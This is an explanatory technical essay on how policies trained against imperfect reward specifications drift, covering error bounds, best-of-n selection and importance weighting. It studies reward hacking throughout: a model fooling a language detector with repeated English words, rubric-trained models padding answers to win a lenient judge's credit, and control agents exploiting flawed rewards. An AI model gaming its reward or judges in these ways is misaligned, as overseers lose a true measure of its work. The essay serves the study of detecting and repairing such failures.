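Engineers can bound the trained policy's error rate even if they know only how far it has moved from the base policy. Let p be the base policy's rate of some error, such as 1% for false acceptances, and q the trained policy's rate of the same error.

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of rollouts. If it equals t, then by definition

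q ≤ p + t.

A distance of 0.1 allows a 1% error to reach 11%.

A limit on the density ratio works better for rare errors. If no rollout is more than M times as likely under the trained policy as under the base policy, then

q ≤ Mp.

For the ideal solution with β = 0.2, M is about 4.87, so the bound is 4.87%, which equals the false acceptance rate. The ratio for a single rollout is its importance weight, which engineers can also use to try to re-weight old verdicts. They can calculate it from the two policies' action probabilities, because the environment's probabilities cancel. M is harder to determine because it has to cover every possible rollout, including unsampled ones.

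The KL divergence is an average, so the engineers can estimate it from the trained policy's rollouts. Sorting rollouts into errors and non-errors can't increase the divergence, so

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π‖π₀).

The largest q that satisfies this inequality is the bound. For an error that starts at 1%, it gives:

| Divergence | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2.7% |
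| 0.1 nats | 8% |
| 0.5 nats | 22% |
| 1 nat | 36% |
| 1.45 nats | 46% |
| 4.6 nats | 100% |

These are the highest rates any policy can reach at each distance, and a policy that reaches one of them doesn't earn the most reward possible at that distance. At 0.5 nats, the policy with 22% false acceptances has only 37% of its rollouts accepted, while the policy that earns the most reward has 66% accepted and a false acceptance rate of 3.3%. The ideal solution with β = 0.2 lies at 1.45 nats, where the bound is 46% but the actual rate is 4.9%. The divergence alone doesn't determine the error, because the same divergence can result from making accepted rollouts in general more likely or from making wrongly accepted ones more likely.

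These bounds limit how often errors occur but not how large they are, so they don't limit the average of a score that has no maximum. Suppose a glitch earns a million points. A policy that raises the glitch's frequency from one in a billion to one in a thousand gains about 1,000 points on average, at a divergence of only 0.013 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail when the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Some policies then achieve arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the base policy. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors. A plain accept-or-reject reward avoids the problem because it never exceeds 1.

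### Picking the best of several rollouts

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to optimize against a score and requires no training. The engineers run the base policy n times and keep the rollout with the highest score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares this method with an approximation of the ideal KL-penalized solution, computed from 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, and finds that true reward follows the same growth pattern under both.

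Suppose the robot's wrongly accepted rollouts all score higher than every other rollout. The selected rollout is then wrong whenever the n runs include at least one of them, which happens with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This gives about 15% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100. Selection can't make any rollout more than n times as likely, so the density-ratio bound for n = 16 is 16%, slightly above the actual figure of roughly 15%.

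The result depends heavily on where the wrong rollouts rank. The engineers could instead select at random among the accepted rollouts, or select the largest safety margin, with the wrong share constant within each of the three margin bands:

| Rollouts drawn | Random choice among accepted | Largest safety margin | Wrong rollouts score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
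| 16 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 15% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 2.7% | 63% |

The third column rises and then falls. With 16 rollouts, the largest margin is often between 20 and 50 cm, where wrong acceptances are most common, but with 100 rollouts it is nearly always above 50 cm. The same rule, base policy and false acceptance rate can lead to an error of 2.7% or 63%, depending on a ranking that the accept-or-reject table doesn't show.

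### Why false acceptances matter more

The rule wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the base policy's rollouts equally often, but the two errors affect training differently. A robot that finds a bad rollout the rule accepts can repeat it and earn full reward without doing the job. When the rule rejects a good rollout, the robot gets no reward for it but can often find another good rollout that the rule accepts.

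In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case on arithmetic problems, with a checker that rejected every answer written in English. At first, it rejected nearly all correct answers. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic, so the checker's errors mainly delayed its learning. Another, OLMo, inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. When a checker instead systematically accepted some wrong answers, the models usually stayed permanently below the accuracy they reached with a perfect checker.

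False acceptances can also be worse than false rejections when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite a code-generation experiment in which the rates of the two errors added up to 0.7. The trained model scored 16.0 when the false rejection rate was higher and 14.6 when the false acceptance rate was higher, compared with 20.8 without errors.

False rejections can still do lasting harm. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every good answer in some subject, training provides no useful signal there. In the warehouse, the specification falsely rejects the robot's swerves around falling pallets, so training makes those swerves rarer. The false rejections then disappear from the statistics even though pallets still fall, and the lower error rate may only mean that the robot has stopped avoiding them.

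### Error rates and real value

A robot can improve even as its disagreement rate rises. The manager approves of 20% of the base policy's rollouts and 95% of the filtered model's, while the disagreement rate rises from 2% to 5%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful the extra mistakes are. Suppose each approved rollout is worth 1, each false acceptance is worth −C, and other failures are worth 0. The average rollout is then worth 0.20 − 0.01C for the base policy and 0.95 − 0.05C for the filtered model. Training makes the robot worse if a false acceptance does more than about 19 times as much harm as a success does good, for example because an overhanging box could injure someone.

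Stroebl and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for programs. When they set the harm of a false pass at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

A rule with no errors can also be a poor source of reward if its reward varies too little. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on training time that grows as reward variance shrinks, in proportion to variance^(−1/3). The refined rule accepts 20% of base-policy rollouts, so its reward variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An error-free rule that accepted one rollout in 10,000 would have a variance of about 0.0001, making the lower limit about 12 times longer, other things being equal.

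Some scoring errors even help training. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall for a long time on common, mediocre outputs before it finds better ones. A score that wrongly marks those outputs low can prevent this. A robot that earns half credit for reaching the shelf without stopping might keep doing that, but earning nothing would give it more incentive to learn to stop.

### Errors that training can't reach

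Training can increase false acceptances only to the extent that the policy controls the situations that cause them. If the warehouse's order system assigns the boxes and 5% of them are wide, overhanging boxes can cause false acceptances in at most 5% of rollouts, whatever the robot learns. If the robot chooses which boxes to carry, this limit no longer applies.

A policy can't learn to seek out random errors either. If the rule accepted 1.25% of bad rollouts and rejected 5% of good ones purely by chance, a good rollout would earn an average reward of 0.95 and a bad one 0.0125, so training would still favour good rollouts. If the manager then approved of 90% of the robot's rollouts, the false acceptance rate would fall from 1% to 0.125%. The false rejection rate would rise to 4.5%, so the disagreement rate would more than double even though the robot had improved.

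Very rare errors may have no effect because the robot never encounters them. An error that occurs once in a billion rollouts of the base policy has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in 100,000 rollouts. Shang and colleagues prove that, for their simplified policy, sufficiently improbable errors hardly change the result even if training takes every possible output into account. But the maximum starting probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time. For outputs described by feature vectors of length 1, one unit of training time and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the errors must begin below about five in a million, which is far below the robot's 1%.

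A behavior that the specification wrongly rewards can spread during training even if it starts out rare. Egashira and colleagues rewarded a language model for using particular three-token phrases, whether or not its answer was correct. Rare phrases became rarer if they tended to accompany wrong answers, but those that tended to accompany correct answers spread along with those answers, and the model then earned reward for the phrase alone. A wide-box route could spread in the same way if the robot learned it together with a good way of reaching the shelf.

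Gupta and Joshi describe a set of programming tasks whose tests had natural errors that let some wrong programs pass. These false positives inflated the training reward, but they did not become more frequent over 800 training steps, and accuracy on separate tests was unaffected.

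## What has been observed when policies are trained against imperfect specifications?

In theory, the same disagreement rate before training can lead to very different error rates afterwards. To see what happens in practice, researchers have trained policies against specifications with known flaws and compared the results with a better source of judgment. Most of these experiments use a stronger language model or a simulated "true" reward as that source, because people would have to give fresh verdicts for every new policy. These substitutes make mistakes of their own, so growing disagreement between a specification and a substitute during training is only indirect evidence of what people would have decided.

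### Accuracy on held-out pairs as a forecast

Much of the evidence concerns reward models, neural networks trained to score text using people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers usually compare reward models by how accurately they rank the answers in a fixed set of held-out pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) tested whether a more accurate reward model also produces a better policy.

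They built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect specifications, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they calculated

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀)),

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized against the imperfect reward, and π\* is the policy optimized against the true one. A value of 1 means that the imperfect reward worked as well as the true one, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse.

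The Spearman correlation (a rank correlation, like Kendall's tau) between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but some with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. The ten reward models differed mainly in the amount of random noise in their labels. Reward models in real use also differ in data and design, so their accuracy may predict policy quality less well.

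Wen and colleagues also tried a test set of responses from the starting policy, much as the warehouse engineers test their rule on the base policy's own rollouts. This had no clear advantage over a mixture of responses from other models. With the starting policy's responses, the correlation for PPO was 0.65 instead of 0.61, a difference within the margin of error, and the correlation for best-of-n was 0.64 instead of 0.75.

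The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy best predicted PPO results when the test pairs matched a very good response with a middling one, and best-of-n results when they matched a middling response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively and ends up among highly ranked responses, so the reward model has to be accurate on those. In the robot example, the error after selection likewise depended on where the wrong rollouts ranked.

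Accuracy also predicted PPO results less well as the test prompts differed more from those used to evaluate the policy. On mathematics questions, its correlation with PPO results was only 0.15, compared with 0.61 for best-of-n.

A more recent test found a weaker link. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, collected 2,830 pairs of answers in which one answer follows a particular user's criteria and the other ignores them, although both are otherwise good. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs and used each one to improve a small language model. A larger model, given the user's criteria, judged the results. The Spearman correlation between the accuracy ranking and the judged results was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO.

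Ma and colleagues describe this correlation as strong, but about a quarter of random orderings of six models would reach 0.37 or more. The narrow confidence intervals they report don't solve this problem, because they describe the accuracy of each reward model, and there are still only six to rank. The correlation does exceed the 0.03 to 0.14 they measured for two older personalized test sets, and measures that weight the best reward models more heavily give better results. The model judge agreed with human ratings on which answer was better in 97.5% of the benchmark pairs, but those pairs were built to have a large contrast, so the figure may not hold for the answers of trained policies.

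### Why equally accurate rewards can train differently

Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have the low reward variance that slows training. Razin and colleagues use their lower limit on training time to prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with another that ranks nearly every pair incorrectly.

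Suppose a reward model correctly ranks the best of 1,000 possible outputs above all the others but misranks every other pair. It gets only 999 of the 499,500 pairs right, an accuracy of 0.2%, yet training against it can still lead the policy to the best output. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for each output. In some of Razin and colleagues' experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

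Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a practical version of this problem. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly from people's unpublished conversations with AI systems. In most tasks, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The labels come from programs, model judges and manual checks.

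Malik and colleagues report that scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-n results, but they claim only that the scores are a helpful signal for PPO. Results after PPO could be significantly worse if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. Malik and colleagues therefore warn against simply choosing the highest-scoring reward model. Reward variance might explain the worse results, but so might other differences between model families, such as the kinds of answers they produce.

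### Training against a rubric with a weak or strong judge

A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, such as "mentions the main side effects", each with a weight. During training, a language model acts as judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights).

A rubric-based specification can be wrong because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed their experiments to separate these errors.

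One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. The panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

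Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge disagreed with the panel's majority about the starting model's answers. Every 25 steps during training, they counted the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit but all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance. The result probably understates the problem, because the count excluded any criterion that even one panel member accepted.

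| Training judge | Subject | Disagreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 17% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 24% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 8% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns have different denominators, so their difference doesn't measure how much the judge deteriorated. The increase within the last column is more informative. By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the credit the model had newly gained. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase.

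The test before training correctly identified the safer judge. But the 17% disagreement rate did not show that errors would eventually make up most of the new credits, or that the policy would stop improving partway through the run. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

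Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs with the help of another language model. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming one of two required items. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. The remaining 29% were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that lacked the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. An early sample would therefore have shown which kinds of error to expect, though not how many.

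The researchers also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and compared the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the model should learn to write such answers without seeing the rubric, so the two probabilities should converge. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it gave no reason to stop. However, the new measure tracks how well answers satisfy the rubric, so it doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete.

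### When the rubric leaves something out

The clearest evidence of an incomplete rubric comes from the medical run with the stronger judge. A panel of three models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it.

The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by about one point with the stronger judge and by 2.26 points with the weak judge. The trained model did best in the science run with the stronger judge, but even there the panel preferred its answers on only 37.6% of prompts.

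The rubrics are a plausible explanation for the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the decline.

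Suppose the warehouse manager makes held-out judgments of new rollouts by checking whether the robot stopped at the shelf and whether its centre stayed out of the zone. She could discover a faulty position sensor this way, but she could never discover that the rule ignores overhanging boxes, because she would be ignoring them too. To find omissions, she has to judge the rollouts without using the rule as her checklist. The stronger judge's 92% agreement with the panel has the same limitation, since both applied the same rubric.

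The 78.4% still reflects the preferences of language models. The comparison with human graders covered individual criteria, so it provides little evidence about the panel's overall preferences. People who want thorough medical answers might accept some of the extra length, but the loss of factual correctness would be harder to defend. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of settings, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

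### Training scores that rise as quality falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar decline on questions from outside the training data. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The stronger model cost about 20 times as much, which is why developers rarely use such a model to grade every answer during training.

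On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical prompts, the largest model's scores from both judges rose at first. Its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score from the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak.

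If a judge were always too strict or too lenient by the same amount, its whole curve would shift up or down, but this couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change along with the policy. They therefore also inspected the answers, which late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In the science run, every late answer reached the length limit. The training judge's mistakes were almost entirely false acceptances. At step 600, it wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of criteria.

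Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the answers to a given prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The results for the largest model were:

| Test set | Criteria ignored | Stronger judge, peak | Stronger judge, steps 400–600 | Gap between judges, steps 400–600 | Training judge, questions like those in training |
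|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 98.0% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points | 97.6% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points | 94.8% |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points | 95.7% |

Anyone who saw only the last column would have concluded that all four runs had gone extremely well.

The idea behind the remedy is that random omission adds the most noise to rewards that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each beat the average by one point under the full rubric, the first because of one criterion and the second because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers lose half their lead on average. But the standard deviation of that lead is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second, so training gets a steadier signal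 from improvements spread across many criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation for the method but haven't shown that it explains the results.

A shortcut can survive if two criteria reward the same thing. If each is left out independently with a 50% chance, both are left out together only a quarter of the time. Leaving out similar criteria as a group raises this to half, and it further improved scores from the stronger judge in both subjects and at every model size.

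These methods slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria ignored, the ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with none ignored. The smallest model gained nothing on HealthBench-Hard from ignoring half the criteria. Each condition also had only one run. The experiments in *Rubric Dropout* and those by Mahmoud and colleagues both come from Scale AI and share a source of rubrics and a weak judge, so they are not fully independent evidence.

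### Repairing a reward function with preferences

Similar failures occur in control tasks, where the true reward can be an explicit formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their correction method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, on four tasks with misleading hand-written rewards:

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep the highway fast |
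| Pandemic control | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low |
| Glucose control | Gives priority to the cost of treatment | The policy saves money at the expense of a simulated diabetes patient's health |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Treats tomatoes as watered if the agent stands at a sprinkler | The agent goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

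The method keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction g for each step:

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = hand-written reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. In the warehouse, a reward that pays for every delivery might need a negative correction only at steps where a box hangs over the zone. Learning this correction should take fewer judgments than learning the whole reward from scratch.

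Each round starts by training a policy on the current reward. The program then compares its rollouts with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. An evaluator says which rollout in each pair is better, and the program fits g to all the preferences so far. It does this by minimizing the sum of three terms:

- a standard preference loss, which is high when the repaired reward contradicts the recorded preferences;
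- λ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly;
- λ times the average of g(τ)² for the preferred rollout in each of the other pairs.

Here g(τ) is the total correction along a rollout. The middle term discourages changes where the hand-written reward already agrees with the evaluator. The last term discourages changes to the better rollout of a misranked pair, so the program mostly fixes the ranking by lowering the reward of the worse one. The weight λ shrinks as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the preferences can eventually override these assumptions.

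Without the last two terms, the program on the tomato grid gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, because that policy won most early comparisons even though it watered only a few tomatoes. The trained policy then copied the reference policy and didn't explore the rest of the grid.

These experiments used preferences simulated from the true reward, with some randomness, instead of human judgments. Each round used 361 preferences for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. The numbers are large because the experiments paired every rollout of one policy with every rollout of the other. For example, 19 rollouts from each policy give 19² = 361 pairs, so those 361 preferences contain information about only 38 rollouts, though a human evaluator would still have to make all 361 comparisons.

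Averaged over three training runs, the repaired rewards produced better policies after two updates than any alternative in three of the four tasks, and matched the best alternative in the fourth, traffic control. By the end of the experiments, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four. It also beat the reference policy every time, and a reference policy with random settings worked about as well. The comparison was somewhat artificial because the researchers chose the learning rates and network sizes using rollouts from a policy trained on the true reward, and engineers in a real project would have no such policy.

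One of the alternatives learned a reward from scratch, and its failure on the tomato grid shows how a reward can fit judged pairs and still train a bad policy. It was trained on 1,800 preferences, many of which favored the rollout that visited more tomatoes. The learned reward counted every visit to a tomato, although only the first visit waters it, so the policy found one tomato and stayed there. The comparisons contained little evidence to distinguish repeat visits from new ones, because the policies in them hadn't yet stayed at one tomato.

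Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards for traffic, pandemic and glucose control and trained new policies on them from different random starting points. All three rewards again produced nearly optimal policies. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, performance held up in traffic control and improved in pandemic control, but eventually deteriorated in glucose control. The glucose reward was adequate for policies similar to those that had produced the comparisons, but further optimization moved the policy away from them. The researchers recommend training a new policy for only as long as the policies used in the repair.

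The paper also proves that, in the limit of infinite data, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences that depend on how far each rollout falls short of the best possible behaviour. The experiments used a finite number of noisy preferences that depended on total reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and doesn't contradict the glucose result.

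### How much a held-out score can tell

A higher held-out score is a reason to prefer a specification, especially if the difference is large. Judges that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria led to much less exploitation than judges that agreed on 76% to 83%. The ranking is much less reliable when scores are similar, and none of these studies provides a way to convert a held-out error rate into the trained policy's error rate.

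Studies disagree about whether a reward model's accuracy is a better guide to the results of best-of-n selection or of training. Results from Wen and colleagues and from Malik and colleagues suggest it is a better guide for best-of-n, as expected if selection moves the policy less than training does. Ma and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation for PPO, but with only six reward models, which is too few to settle the question.

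The evidence is also mixed on whether errors grow with training. They grew under the weak rubric judge but not under the stronger one, and the natural errors in Gupta and Joshi's programming example didn't become more frequent. Continued training was harmful in only one of the three control tasks. The theory allows all of these outcomes, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough to predict which will occur.

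The main gap is the lack of human verdicts on the trained policies themselves. METR asked software maintainers about finished code that had passed automated tests, but it didn't follow a policy through training. To measure the change in human disagreement directly, people would have to judge rollouts from before and after a policy was trained against a fixed specification, without using that specification as their checklist.

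## Can human judgments of the old policy's rollouts be reweighted for the new policy?

Suppose the manager has judged many rollouts of the base policy and none of the trained policy. Importance weighting reuses her old verdicts. Each one counts for more if the trained policy is likelier than the base policy to produce that rollout, and for less if it is less likely. The multiplier is the rollout's importance weight from the density-ratio bound,

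w(τ) = π(τ) / π₀(τ),

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the base policy. Let L(τ) be any error, for example 1 for a false acceptance and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by π₀(τ) inside the average gives

average of L over rollouts of π = average of w × L over rollouts of π₀.

If the trained policy solves the KL-penalized problem with β = 0.2 and success depends only on the robot's choices, an accepted rollout has a weight of 4.87 and a rejected one has a weight of 0.033. With 10 false acceptances in 1,000 judged rollouts, the weighted estimate is 10 × 4.87/1,000, or 4.9%. This is the trained policy's actual false acceptance rate, and the manager can calculate it without watching the trained robot.

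### Why the environment cancels

The engineers don't know how often a forklift blocks an aisle, so they can't calculate π(τ) itself. They don't need to. A trajectory with states s₁, …, s_H and actions a₁, …, a_H has probability

π(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_H|s_H),

where p is the distribution of start states and T gives the environment's transition probabilities. The base policy's probability contains the same p and T, so they cancel in the ratio and leave

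w(τ) = [π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H)/π₀(a_H|s_H)].

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) uses this product to predict a new policy's total reward from old data.

The cancellation requires both policies to face the same warehouse, with the same docks, boxes and traffic. The engineers must also be able to calculate the probability of every logged action under both policies, which is easy for software that chooses actions at random with known probabilities but hard if a human driver sometimes took over. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, states the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding, which means that whoever chose the old actions used no relevant information that is missing from the data. A driver who took over because he heard a pallet creak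 would violate this assumption.

The weights also correct only for how often each rollout occurs. If a camera angle hides overhanging boxes from the manager, her mistaken approvals remain in the reweighted estimate.

### The cost of length

Unequal weights waste judgments, because a few rollouts dominate the average. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n / (average of w² under π₀),

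which is the number of verdicts on the trained policy's own rollouts that would give about the same precision. It is a rule of thumb that treats errors as unrelated to the weights. In the example above, the average squared weight is 4.74, so 1,000 judgments are worth about 211. That is a tolerable price.

The price rises steeply when the policies differ at many steps. Suppose that in every state the squared ratio of action probabilities averages 1.05 under the base policy. This is a small change, equivalent to turning a 50:50 choice into 61:39. The averages multiply from step to step, so after H steps the average squared weight is 1.05 to the power H:

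| Steps | Average squared weight | What 10,000 judgments are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 6,100 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 870 |
| 100 | 131.5 | 76 |
| 200 | 17,293 | less than 1 |

If the old policy makes a 50:50 choice at each of the 100 steps and the new policy makes the same choice 61:39, the median weight is 0.08. About 1.8% of the rollouts, or 180 of the 10,000 the manager would have judged, carry more than half of the total weight.

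Only the steps at which the policies differ affect the weight. If training changed only the robot's choice of route at the dock, the other 99 ratios equal 1 and the weight is the ratio for that choice, however long the trip. The engineers can check this before relying on the method, since calculating the weights takes no human time.

### Reducing the variance

One remedy is to cap the weights. Taufiq notes that this reduces variance but adds bias, and the bias can be large. With a cap of 10 in the 100-step example, 38% of the trained policy's probability is left out of the estimate. If the missing rollouts were all errors, the estimate would be 38 percentage points too low.

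Another option is to average the weights over rollouts that are alike in relevant ways. Foffano and colleagues average the product of ratios over all rollouts with the same start state and total reward. Taufiq's estimator does something similar for single decisions by weighting outcomes instead of actions. With yes-or-no verdicts, averaging does not help if the engineers use the same judged rollouts, because every false acceptance then gets the average weight of the false acceptances and the sum of their weights is unchanged.

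Summaries that a program can calculate are more useful. The earlier calculation with three safety-margin bands needs no long product, and the engineers could group rollouts by dock or box width in the same way. But if the trained robot makes different mistakes within a band, the estimate is wrong and no diagnostic based on margins will reveal the error.

The automatic judge can also help. As before, Y is 1 if the rule disagrees with the manager on a rollout, and F is 1 if it disagrees with the automatic judge. A doubly robust estimate of the trained policy's disagreement rate is

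(mean of F on the trained policy's rollouts) + (mean of w × (Y − F) on the judged base-policy rollouts).

The second term corrects the judge's bias. The weights let it use verdicts on the base policy's rollouts, which ordinary prediction-powered inference can't do for a trained policy. When the judge nearly always agrees with the manager, most of the correction's terms are zero, so large weights add less variance. But Taufiq points out that this estimator still uses the policy ratios and has high variance when the policies are very different.

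### Faults that the old rollouts don't contain

Suppose the base policy triggers some fault once in a million rollouts and the trained policy triggers it once in ten, so each judged example of the fault gets a weight of 100,000. The chance that 10,000 judged rollouts include even one example is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the fault adds nothing to the estimated fault rate because there is no verdict to reweight. If one example does appear, it adds 100,000/10,000, or 1,000%. These contributions average to the correct 10%, but each one is far from it.

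Mathematically, reweighting requires the old policy to give a positive probability to everything the new policy might do. Ackermann and colleagues observe that language models meet this requirement automatically, because they give every possible text a positive probability. The one-in-a-million fault meets it too, but with a finite set of judgments, the old policy must also produce the behaviour often enough for someone to have judged it.

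The engineers can get some warning of this from the weights. The average weight over base-policy rollouts should be close to 1, but it will be close to 0.9 if the fault is missing from the sample. The engineers can also calculate weights for the trained policy's rollouts. If a tenth of these have weights around 100,000, then a tenth of what the robot now does is too rare under the base policy for 10,000 old judgments to cover.

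### Weighted conformal prediction

The conformal calibration described earlier has the same difficulty, since it assumes that the new rollout's score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces these equal probabilities with unequal ones.

Take the 199 rejected rollouts from the base policy, together with one new rejected rollout from the trained policy, and forget which of the 200 is the new one. If it is rollout i, the probability of the whole collection is proportional to the base-policy probabilities of the other 199 times the trained-policy probability of i. That equals the base-policy probability of all 200 times w(i). The chance that rollout i is the new one is therefore

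pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w₂₀₀).

The threshold q is the lowest score for which the calibration rollouts scoring at or below it have a total probability of at least 1 − α. The new rollout's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. Foffano and colleagues give the full proof and add that if the weights are estimates, coverage falls by at most half their average absolute error. An average error of 0.1 could therefore lower coverage by up to 5 percentage points.

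Treating the new score as infinite is harmless when all the weights are equal. But if the new rollout's share of the total weight exceeds α, no finite threshold works and the rule must reject the rollout. With 199 calibration rollouts whose weights average 1, and α = 1%, the rule must reject any new rollout with a weight above 2.01. If the rejected rollouts have weights like those in the 100-step example, more than three quarters of the trained policy's rollouts exceed that limit. The guarantee still holds after a large policy shift, but only because the rule accepts almost no rollouts.

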